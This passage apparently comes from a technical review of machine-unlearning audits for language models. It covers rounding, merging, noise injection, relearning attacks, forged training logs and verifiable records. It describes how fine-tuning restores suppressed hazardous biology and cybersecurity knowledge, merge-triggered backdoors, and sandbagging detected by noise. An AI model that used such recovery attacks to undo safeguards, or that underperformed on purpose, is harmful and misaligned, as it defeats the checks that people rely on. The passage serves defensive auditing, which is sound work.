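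Nearly all this evidence concerns memorised text and invented facts. Yuan and Yuan also tested the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where a treated Zephyr model scored 34.0% before 4-bit rounding and 33.4% after. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method kept hazardous knowledge suppressed at both 8 and 4 bits. These results do not rule out recovery with other methods, but they give no reason to expect rounding alone to restore dangerous knowledge. Some newer methods also resist rounding on copyrighted text. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), recitation of the news articles rose by 4.7 points at 4 bits, to 5.8, still well below the retrained reference's 20.1.

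Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, report recovery in a different set-up, where the removal is a small trained add-on to a frozen model. After unlearning by gradient ascent, simulated 4-bit rounding of the add-on raised accuracy on forgotten TOFU facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. This recovery did not appear when they combined the add-on with the model and rounded the result in the usual way. In their simulation, 8-bit rounding also reduced accuracy to exactly zero, even for methods that had failed to unlearn, although the coarser 4-bit rounding left those models almost unchanged. That looks more like a fault in the simulation than a property of the models.

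An auditor can test for this weakness with little effort by compressing the treated model in the formats people are likely to use, repeating the forget tests, and comparing the results with those of a retrained reference compressed in the same way. If the original is available, the auditor can also count how many weights changed at all. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes a related measure, the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes. A low share is a warning sign, but the example with 100 weights shows that an edit can survive even when most of its changes are lost in rounding.

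### Merging with related models

People often merge public models that descend from the same base. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 160 merged descendants of a single Qwen chat model. Someone could therefore weaken a removal by accident when merging a treated model with other models from the same base.

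Averaging tends to preserve what the merged models have in common. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, giving each copy 1,000 articles that all three shared and 2,000 from its own random selection. They measured memorisation with a ratio that is 1.00 for the untrained GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The average of the three scored 0.24 on the shared articles and about 0.66 on those that only one copy had learned, so it lost much of the memorisation of the unshared articles but not all of it.

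They found the same pattern with shortcuts planted in sentiment classifiers. They trained each classifier to rely on special words that gave away the answer, using a different rule for each. When they averaged the weights of two classifiers, the resulting model largely stopped following either rule but still classified ordinary sentiment correctly. When both classifiers had learned the same rule, the averaged model kept it. Their analysis suggests that models use similar weights for shared knowledge and different weights for the rest.

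Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, repeated the idea with image classifiers, using coloured or patterned patches that indicated the correct label. Accuracy with a patch that only one model had learned dropped quickly as they mixed in the other model, but accuracy with a patch both had learned stayed high. Unshared knowledge lasted longer when one model was a further-trained version of the other than when they had trained the two separately.

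If these results extend to unlearning, merging should also weaken a removal that only one of the merged models has undergone. How much it weakens depends on where the other models came from. Let τ be the removal's task vector, s the weight change from a sibling's own fine-tuning, and c the weight change from the training that first taught the capability to a base model without it. An equal average of the treated model and one sibling gives the following.

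| Source of the sibling | Average of the two models | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The original | θ_original + ½τ + ½s | The removal drops to half strength, so the capability tends to return |
| The treated model | θ_treated + ½s | The removal keeps its full strength |
| A base model that never had the capability | θ_base + ½(c + τ) + ½s | The capability and the removal both drop to half strength, so the result is uncertain |

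Averaging the treated model equally with n siblings fine-tuned from the same original leaves the removal at 1/(n + 1) of its strength. When Cheng and Amiri interpolated between two models, they found strong forgetting only near the treated one, so averaging with even one sibling could bring back much of the capability. However, the capability would come from the sibling, just as it would from the original model, so its return would not show that the treated model had kept any of it or that there was a new danger.

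A sibling of a base model without the capability would give a more informative test, because it could not supply the missing knowledge. Simple arithmetic gives little reason to expect that averaging with such a sibling would restore the capability. In the earlier two-weight example, the suppressed model had a fact worth 3 and a block worth −5, which gave the correct answer a probability of 12%. Averaging with a model that has neither changes these to 1.5 and −2.5, for a total of −1 and a probability of 27%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Real networks are more complicated, and the capability might return if averaging weakens the block proportionally more than the knowledge.

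These predictions apply to averaging. Adding the models' full task vectors would leave the removal at full strength, although the other vectors might still interfere with it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of the same model in several ways. Adding the vectors improved average scores by less than 1% in most cases, and two other methods stayed close to the starting model. A merge of public relatives can therefore still work well enough to be worth testing, but the study did not include unlearned models or measure safety.

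No published experiment seems to have merged an unlearned language model with siblings that never unlearned and measured whether the capability returns. The closest tests use image generators. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed different styles or objects from separate copies of one model and merged the copies. Each removal was present in only one copy, while the others could still draw the concept. They found that many concepts vanish abruptly once the edit passes a certain strength, and they warn that a merge has to keep every removal above its threshold. *MACE* (2024) also reports that a simple weighted sum of separate concept removals makes the erasure less effective. Both findings fit the prediction for siblings that come from the original.

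*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merged two language models that had unlearned the same material, one too strongly and the other too weakly. On a test of whether text was in the training data, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the two scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501. By this measure, the merge averaged out the amount of forgetting, and the removal looked nearly perfect. However, the merged model answered a question about the location of the Eiffel Tower with a string of sixes.

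Merging can also weaken safety training. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular merging methods pass on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise, so one badly aligned model can make the merged model unsafe. They reduced the problem by including safety examples in the data used to choose how to combine the models. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can also deliberately build a model that is safe alone and gives harmful answers only after merging, when a hidden trigger is present. Whoever merges models should therefore repeat the safety and forgetting tests on the result, even if each model was tested separately.

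### Reconstructing the original from several fine-tunes

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct an unpublished model from several models fine-tuned from it. The method requires that the fine-tuning used low-rank updates, which change each weight matrix along only a few directions. The paper demonstrates it on the image generator Stable Diffusion and on a version of the Mistral language model trained to follow human preferences.

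Each published matrix has the form

W_i = W + L_i

where W is the unknown earlier matrix and L_i is a low-rank change. One published matrix cannot reveal W, because many different starting points could lead to it. Several matrices narrow the choice, since a single W has to lie within a low-rank change of all of them. With enough sufficiently different fine-tunes, only one candidate fits. This differs from transferring a task vector between models or averaging with a public base, because the goal is to recover the earlier weights themselves.

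For an unlearned model, the risk depends on which model the releases have in common. If a developer unlearns a capability once and then publishes several specialised versions of the treated model, the method would reconstruct the treated model, without the capability. The original is at risk if the developer returns to it for each release and applies a separate low-rank removal every time. A developer might have good reason to do this, since Lee and colleagues found that image generators kept far more of their other abilities when each round of unlearning started from the original instead of building on the previous round. Nobody appears to have tested the reconstruction on a series of unlearned models. Removals that change the weights along many directions would not meet the method's conditions.

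### Adding random noise

Noise injection needs only the treated model. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They added increasing amounts of random noise to models' weights. Ordinary models became steadily worse, while sandbagging models could improve, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying ability.

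Adding random noise to the weights can recover a capability only if the block on it is more fragile than the capability itself. The noise is almost perpendicular to the weight change that created the block, so it leaves nearly all of that change in place. Refusal seems fragile enough, since it collapsed before other abilities did when Peng and colleagues randomly changed model weights.

Unlearned knowledge may be harder to expose with random noise. In the rounding experiments, 4-bit storage changed nearly every weight, but a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself. It restored much of the forgotten text when the edit lay in weights near zero, where rounding cancelled it, and little when the edit was spread more widely. Random noise cannot cancel an edit as rounding can, so a treated model could pass a noise test and still reveal the forgotten text after compression.

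An increase in the score can also mislead. Some removal methods push a model's score below chance, so noise that destroys the model will raise it. On a test with four options, a model that scores 10% would rise to about 25% if noise made its answers random. An auditor should count only improvement above chance and add the same noise to a retrained reference where one exists.

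## Confirming a result by fine-tuning

Each arithmetic test tries only a few changes to the weights, so a removal that survives all of them may still be easy to undo. Yuan and Yuan found that rounding hardly changed a treated Zephyr model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. But *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that fine-tuning the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU restored most of its lost accuracy on WMDP. An auditor should therefore confirm an arithmetic result with a relearning attack, which needs only the treated model.

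### Why fine-tuning finds more

An arithmetic test chooses a direction d in advance and checks the model at θ_treated + λd for a few values of λ. A relearning attack searches for the change itself:

min over δ of L(θ_treated + δ)

Here δ (delta) is the change to the weights and L is the loss on the attacker's training data. Training recalculates the gradient at every step, so each step follows whichever of billions of possible directions lowers the loss fastest at that point.

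Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much difference this makes. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved checkpoints during unlearning. These checkpoints and one model published by other researchers made 65 treated models. They ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best checkpoint from four of the methods. ELM is another unlearning method, and TAR is a method designed to withstand fine-tuning.

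| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps recovered more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful. TAR withstood the fine-tuning, but it had left the model barely able to hold a conversation. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step is too little to teach a model a broad range of biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

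The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 of the 65 when the UK AI Security Institute supplied private prompt attacks that the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might bring out, which is useful even for a model whose weights stay private. It is less useful as an exact forecast, since milder changes, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. All 65 models also descend from one original, and most are checkpoints from the same few training runs, so they are far from 65 independent tests.

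### What to compare it with

Fine-tuning can teach a capability as well as uncover one, so the auditor should fine-tune the treated model and a retrained reference on the same data with the same settings, then compare how fast each improves and the highest score it reaches. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU needed 50 steps to match the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data, while a model that had never seen the forget set needed 350. This sevenfold difference is evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in place. The highest score matters mainly on questions that the fine-tuning data do not answer, because both models can eventually memorise the answers they are trained on.

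*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) turns the whole curve into one number. After each round of fine-tuning, it computes

y_t = (p_t − p_0) / (p_original − p_0)

where p_t is the average probability of the forgotten answers after round t, p_0 is the probability before the attack and p_original is the original model's. The score is the average height of this curve. If a treated model's values are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the average height is 0.52. A reference with values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.18. The raw rise in accuracy is a worse measure, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out, because it depends on the starting point. A model that goes from 10% to 40% has risen more than one that goes from 30% to 50%, but it ends up knowing less.

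The reference model should differ from the treated model only in the capability at issue. The comparison policy in the robot test did not meet this standard. An auditor who can't afford a reference model could instead fine-tune the treated model on facts about invented people, like the 48 whom Kaleem never taught any model about, and compare how fast it learns those facts with how fast it relearns the forgotten ones.

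A damaged model can look robust because it has trouble learning anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, relearning raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 points after RMU and 30 after a variant of it, but by little in models whose general behaviour had collapsed. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it may teach a model a trick for passing the test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested models without showing them the options. An auditor should do the same, because otherwise a rise from 25% to 46% could come from this trick alone.

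### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the others separates recovery from new learning. It works because most removals seem to block many facts in the same way. Suppose a model's score for the correct answer to question i is

s_i = g · w_i

where w_i is the stored fact and g is a gate that all the facts share. A suppressed model has g = 0.1 and w_i = 3 for every fact. An erased model has g = 1 and w_i = 0. Someone now takes one training step on fact 1, which changes each weight by 0.2 times its effect on s_1.

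In the suppressed model, the gate's effect on s_1 is w_1 = 3, so the step raises g from 0.1 to 0.7. This raises the score for fact 2, which was not in the training data, from 0.3 to 2.1. With two possible answers, the probability of the correct one rises from 57% to 89%. In the erased model, w_1 is zero, so the gate has no effect on s_1. The step raises w_1 to 0.2, but the probability of the correct answer for fact 2 stays at 50%.

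Deeb and Roger ran this test on Llama 3 8B. They divided each set of facts into five parts, fine-tuned the treated model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The facts had to be independent, so that knowing some of them would not help anyone guess the rest. Their definition of complete removal is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to a question, U(θ) is the treated model's weights and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after a complete removal would be no different.

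They tried GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers, and kept only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. They measured

recovery rate = treated model's accuracy on the held-out facts / original model's accuracy on them

after fine-tuning both models in the same way. For facts from pretraining, including the dates of historical events and the WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This ratio is somewhat generous because it does not subtract guessing. If the original scores 64% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means that the treated model scores about 56%. On Kaleem's scale, with the reference at 25%, that is a recovered share of 80%. Most of the knowledge had still survived.

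The results were different for invented birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates stayed below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same attack, so the birthdays shared little that fine-tuning could teach. If the original model scored close to 100%, the recovery rate for the model that never learned them would be about 31%, so the other two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so a removal that passes there may fail on knowledge from pretraining.

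To check that the test detects suppression, researchers built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. But the test could miss a removal that blocks each fact separately. It is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

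Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text that contained none of the forgotten answers. On a ten-point scale for answers to WMDP questions, Zephyr scored 5.92 originally and 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on general information from public articles on related subjects raised the score to 6.2. This is slightly higher than the original score, so part of the gain probably came from a change in how the model answered. A test on a Harry Potter novel gives clearer evidence. Overlap with the book's exact text fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after gradient ascent, then rose to 0.78 after fine-tuning on general facts about three characters, which could not have supplied the book's wording.

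The text in these experiments was at least loosely related to what had been removed, although people sometimes describe this as recovery from unrelated data. Hu and colleagues also taught a model to follow one name with another, made it unlearn the pair, and fine-tuned it on different kinds of text. The pair returned in every test after training on English text that ended with the first name, in 20% of tests after training on other English names, and in 9% after training on gibberish. It also returned more readily if the two names had often appeared together in the original training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes such recoveries to shared syntax. An auditor should therefore vary the subject and sentence structure of the fine-tuning text.

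*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tracks a single concept inside a model built to be easy to interpret. After gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, the concept became detectable again once the model was fine-tuned on data that left it out. Both methods had largely preserved the model's encoding of the concept. After removal with a distillation-based method, the concept returned only with difficulty, even when the fine-tuning data included it.

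### How removal methods compare

Sharpness-aware unlearning prepares a model for small changes to its weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, train the model to minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ) + c · L_r(θ)

where L_f is low when the model has forgotten, L_r is the loss on the retain set and c is a positive setting. The model must keep forgetting after the worst change δ of length at most ρ (rho). To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of ρ‖∇L_f(θ)‖, which flattens the surface around the treated model. Each step needs one extra gradient calculation, so the method costs far less than retraining.

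They tested sharpness-aware training by adding it to NPO and then fine-tuning the unlearned Zephyr models on small samples of the forget set. Before this attack, the models trained with ordinary NPO and the sharpness-aware version both scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions. After an attack with 20 examples, ordinary NPO scored 43% and the sharpness-aware version 30%. With 60 examples, they scored 63% and 55%, compared with about 64% for the original Zephyr. The training protects the model only within a distance ρ, and nothing stops an attacker from moving the weights further. General knowledge was also low, at 44% for ordinary NPO and 42% for the sharpness-aware version, compared with the 58% that Li and colleagues measured before unlearning. The later study that found only slight and inconsistent gains from this training is another reason not to rely on it.

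Lee and colleagues suppressed either Korean or multiplication and division in small models, then distilled those models by training randomly initialised networks to imitate their outputs. The new networks learned the missing ability much more slowly than the suppressed models relearned it, and in some cases about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would need labels for all of it.

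Distillation requires a new training run, which is its main drawback. A variant that uses less computation damages the suppressed model and then repairs it. At its strongest setting, this variant matched filtering but saved less than half of the computation. The evidence from realistic models is weaker. On WMDP, the researchers repaired Gemma-2-2B with only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original pretraining, and the trade-off between usefulness and resistance was similar to that of other methods. The result also depends on the suppressed model. In the arithmetic tests, the model suppressed with RMU had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for another method, and distillation helped it less.

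Filtering keeps the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of those to drop. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

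Data filtering costs little only for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, because filtering an existing model's data means paying for the whole training run again. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps are not many for a determined attacker, though good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

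The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. Circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages at once. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

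### Why a fresh start leaves less to reverse

Ordinary unlearning usually leaves most of the original model's features in place, so fine-tuning only has to cancel the part of the task vector τ that blocks their use. In the gate example, it does this by raising g.

A model trained on filtered data never receives a gradient from the missing facts, so in the example its w_i stay at zero. Distilling the suppressed model into a randomly initialized network has nearly the same effect, because training cannot add a fact that the suppressed model's outputs do not reveal. Either way, there is no gate to open, and an attacker has to supply the knowledge. Some of it may still get through, since a filter can miss documents and the suppressed model's outputs may contain faint traces of what it knows.

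The size of the advantage varies widely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models with 1.8 billion parameters needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as many when the filter removed individual tokens. RMU also fell further behind as the models grew. These results measure how much training it takes to match an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues measured test scores, so the figures are not directly comparable.

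*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) builds removal into the architecture, so that a developer can switch off the part of the model that holds the Harry Potter books. With that part switched off, the model relearned the books at nearly the same rate as a retrained one. Fine-tuning reversed NPO on a standard model within ten steps.

Developers who keep control of the weights have a cheaper option. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning, but adding the removal's task vector again afterwards restored some of the forgetting:

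θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + τ

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could do this after every job. It gives no protection once someone has downloaded the weights.

### Combining the two tests

In the table, "recovery" means that the treated model regains more of the capability than a retrained reference gains from the same operation. Rounding and adding random noise are the main tests that use only the treated weights.

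| Arithmetic test | Fine-tuning test | What the results support | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the treated weights alone | Recovery | Suppression, with two independent kinds of evidence; the resistance and equivalence claims fail | Whether the result holds on new questions |
| Recovery from the treated weights alone | No recovery | Suppression; the relearning attack was probably too weak | Other training data and settings |
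| Recovery only with another model's weights | Recovery | Suppression, on the evidence of fine-tuning | Whether the training data could have taught the answers |
| Recovery only with another model's weights | No recovery | No good evidence of leftover knowledge, since the other model may have supplied it | Rounding, noise and a stronger relearning attack |
| No recovery | Recovery | Suppression that the chosen directions missed | Held-out facts, to rule out new learning |
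| No recovery | No recovery | Resistance to attacks of the tested strength; consistent with erasure | Whether the model still works and can learn other subjects |

A clear recovery is stronger evidence than several failed attacks, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to erasure. Deeb and Roger had to search extensively over training settings to defeat RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but they then reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. Lee and colleagues run each attack at several learning rates and report the most successful run. An auditor should do the same for both the treated model and the reference.

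A treated model can also learn the removed subject more slowly than a model that never saw it. In *DETER* (2026), suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering the data more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning compared with filtering alone. Such a result supports a strong resistance claim, but not the claim that the model is equivalent to one that never saw the material, because the two would learn it at different speeds.

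## What an auditor can certify, and what the weights give away

An auditor can conclude much more from the arithmetic and fine-tuning tests when they recover a capability than when they fail. If a treated model regains the capability and a reference model put through the same test does not, the capability was still in the treated weights and the claim of erasure is false. If every test fails, the auditor knows only that those tests did not recover the capability.

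An auditor can draw only a limited conclusion from failed attempts to restore a capability. Suppose the auditor draws 300 prompts at random from a large pool and none brings the capability back. If 1% of the pool worked, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1%. This result is no evidence about prompts outside the pool, and it is only weak evidence that an attacker searching for a single working prompt would fail.

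### Putting the asymmetry into numbers and words

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, build this asymmetry into a statistical test of the equivalence claim, where ε limits how far removal may differ from retraining. In each run, they train a model on a random half of the candidate data batches, then unlearn that half. They never train the model on the other half. The auditor then examines the model after unlearning and guesses which batches it was trained on.

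In the simplest case there are two batches, one unlearned and one never seen. If the removal meets the definition with δ = 0, then

chance of a correct guess ≤ e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

The 2 appears because each possible treated model may differ from the retrained one by up to ε, so two treated models may differ from each other by up to 2ε. An auditor who guesses correctly 90% of the time over many runs can conclude that ε is at least about 1.1. An auditor who is right half the time can conclude only that ε is at least zero, which is true for every procedure, including one that unlearns nothing.

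On small images and Shakespeare's text, methods without a formal guarantee, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50. Methods with a formal guarantee had very small bounds, which are consistent with the guarantee but don't prove it. A badly designed audit can also produce a small bound that is falsely reassuring, because the result depends on the auditor's choices. Methods without a guarantee leak most visibly when the auditor uses many small batches, while the others require fewer, larger batches for the auditor to do better than guessing. The test needs repeated training runs, so it is better suited to judging a removal procedure on small models than a single large released model.

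An audit report could describe a successful recovery like this:

> After [operation], the treated model scored [x]% on questions whose answers the operation did not supply. A reference model without the capability scored [y]% after the same operation. The treated weights still contained the capability, so the claim of erasure is false.

If nothing came back, the wording should be more limited:

> We tried [list of attacks] with up to [n] examples and [n] hours of computation. None raised the treated model's score more than [x] points above the reference's. The same attacks restored a capability that we had hidden in a test model. The treated model resisted attacks of this kind and size, but we cannot say whether the capability is absent from its weights.

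The sentence about the test model shows that the attacks can work. For mixed results, the decision table in the previous section gives the conclusion to use instead.

### Why weights cannot prove what a model learned from

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor can never prove from the treated weights alone that they came from training without the forget set.

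Their argument starts from the way training uses data. Each step averages the gradients of a small batch of b examples:

w_next = w − η · (1/b) · [g(x₁) + … + g(x_b)]

Here g(x) is the gradient for example x and η is the step size. Only the batch's average gradient affects the weights. Suppose a batch contains Alice's record, with a gradient of 5 for some weight, and another record with a gradient of 1. Two other people's records, with gradients of 2 and 4, also average 3 and would move the weight to the same value.

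If the developer has kept a log of the weights and the batch at every training step, a verifier can check it by recomputing some of the steps and allowing for small numerical errors. When Alice asks the developer to delete her data, the developer can replace each batch in the log that contains her record with one that does not but produces almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The new log passes the check and describes a training run without Alice's record, even though the weights haven't changed, so whether they count as "unlearned" depends on which log one reads.

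Larger batches make forging easier. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples, the chance that the average update of a batch of b examples is more than d from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bd²). With σ² = 1 and d = 0.1, this bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches both within d of the mean are within 2d of each other, so a forger can substitute one for the other. On a small digit recogniser, a simple random search with batches of 1,000 found substitutes that reproduced the logged weights to within about 0.000001.

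Thudi and colleagues conclude that proof of unlearning has to concern the process: which algorithm the developer ran, and on which data.

### How easy forging is in practice

Recomputing the steps in an honest log produces small errors, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order. A forged log passes as honest only if its errors are similarly small. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of error on four small networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, the honest error was at most about 0.000001. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier who has measured the honest error can therefore catch these forgeries.

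There are two exceptions. The forging error was sometimes as small as the honest one when the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and the training used bfloat16. Recomputing on a different processor can also raise the honest error by a factor of 100, so a strict verifier might reject an honest developer. The largest network tested had fewer than 6 million weights, and it is unclear how the errors would compare in a large language model.

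Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that only a tiny share of all possible data points can imitate a given update to within a tolerance t. Under their general assumptions, the upper limit on that share shrinks like t^((k − r)/2), where k is the number of dimensions in the data and r is the number of directions in which changing the data hardly changes the gradient. If k − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the limit by a factor of ten billion. They infer that forged data would usually look odd enough to detect. This is only partly reassuring, because a forger searches for substitutes instead of drawing them at random, and Thudi and colleagues found substitutes among ordinary training images.

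### Whether the argument covers capabilities

The forging argument concerns a model's history, while a capability claim concerns what the model can do, now or after a stated amount of further training. Two models with identical weights give the same answers and respond in the same way to the same fine-tuning, whatever data produced them. A developer whose treated model answers hazardous questions after a few steps of fine-tuning therefore can't defend itself with a forged log. A developer could also honestly leave every document on a list out of training and still end up with a dangerous model, if other documents teach the same things.

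An auditor can therefore test the behaviour and resistance claims on the weights, within the limits of the attacks tried. No test on the weights alone can confirm the equivalence claim, because it refers to retraining. Such tests can still count strongly against it, for example when a treated model relearns far faster than retrained models do.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited. Instead of comparing against such a model, it tests the model's outputs for statistical independence, so no reference model is needed. But a model that only suppresses the capability could pass a test on outputs alone, so an auditor would still need to try changing the weights.

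Forging is probably also much harder for a whole subject than for one record. Leaving Alice out of a batch of a thousand barely changes the average. To forge a training run without biology, a developer would need other text that moves the weights the way biology papers do. The large errors that Suliman and colleagues found when they replaced whole batches suggest that this would be hard, although they didn't test removing a subject.

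### Checks that a dishonest developer could pass

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to cheat two checks of a developer's claim to have retrained a model without someone's data. In a backdoor check, the data's owner plants marked examples before training, later requests their deletion, and tests whether the mark still triggers a wrong answer. In a reproduction check, a verifier recomputes the logged retraining steps.

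One way to cheat is to retrain but replace each deleted example with a lookalike from the remaining data. The other is to edit the old training log without retraining. The table shows how well each model classified the supposedly deleted pictures in CIFAR-10.

| Model | Score on deleted pictures | Reproduction check | Backdoor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Not applicable | Fails |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | Passes | Passes |
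| Retraining with lookalikes | 82.4 to 83.8 | Passes with no error | Passes |
| Edited log | 100 | Passes if the verifier tolerates errors of about 0.001 | Fails |

These results are less alarming than the paper's title. The cheat that passed both checks kept almost nothing that honest retraining would have lost, and it took at least as much computation. One version did keep more on handwritten digits, scoring 98.2, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining and 99.5 for the original. Editing the log takes little computation and keeps everything, but it fails the backdoor check. An error of 0.001 is also far above the honest errors that Suliman and colleagues measured in 32-bit arithmetic, although the honest error reached about 0.0006 in bfloat16. Using both checks with a strict tolerance would probably have caught every cheat worth attempting here. However, an auditor who arrives after training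 can't use the backdoor check, because someone has to plant the marked examples beforehand.

### Verifiable training records

Several proposals would make the training log harder to fake. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has the developer commit in advance to the random seed that training will use. Because models briefly overfit to data they have just seen, a verifier can also test whether a given example was in a recent batch. These checks caught every known attack on earlier training logs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating a large training run would take as much compute as the original, and describes a check that recomputes only the stretches between a few pairs of saved weights.

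*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a developer prove it retrained without certain data while revealing neither the data nor the model. Proving that the computation was correct does not prevent forging, because a developer could correctly compute updates on carefully chosen batches. The scheme therefore makes the choice of batches depend on publicly checkable randomness. This still fails if the remaining data contain a near-copy of the deleted example, so the developer must also supply a proof that flags such copies. The scheme covers full retraining, and most developers use unlearning to avoid that expense.

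Hardware could also keep the record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would log the computation and fingerprints of the training data. The design could even support claims that a developer did not perform some operation. According to the paper, the gap between existing hardware and a system that could withstand a hostile state is substantial but narrowing. *AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates signed training records in software, but only for a few approved workflows, all classification or regression.

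Even a perfect record would show only which removal procedure the developer ran, not whether the procedure works. A developer could prove that it had applied RMU, and a short fine-tuning run could still bring the hazardous knowledge back. An auditor needs the record to trust the comparison between the two models, and the recovery tests to judge whether the capability is gone.

### What two versions reveal together

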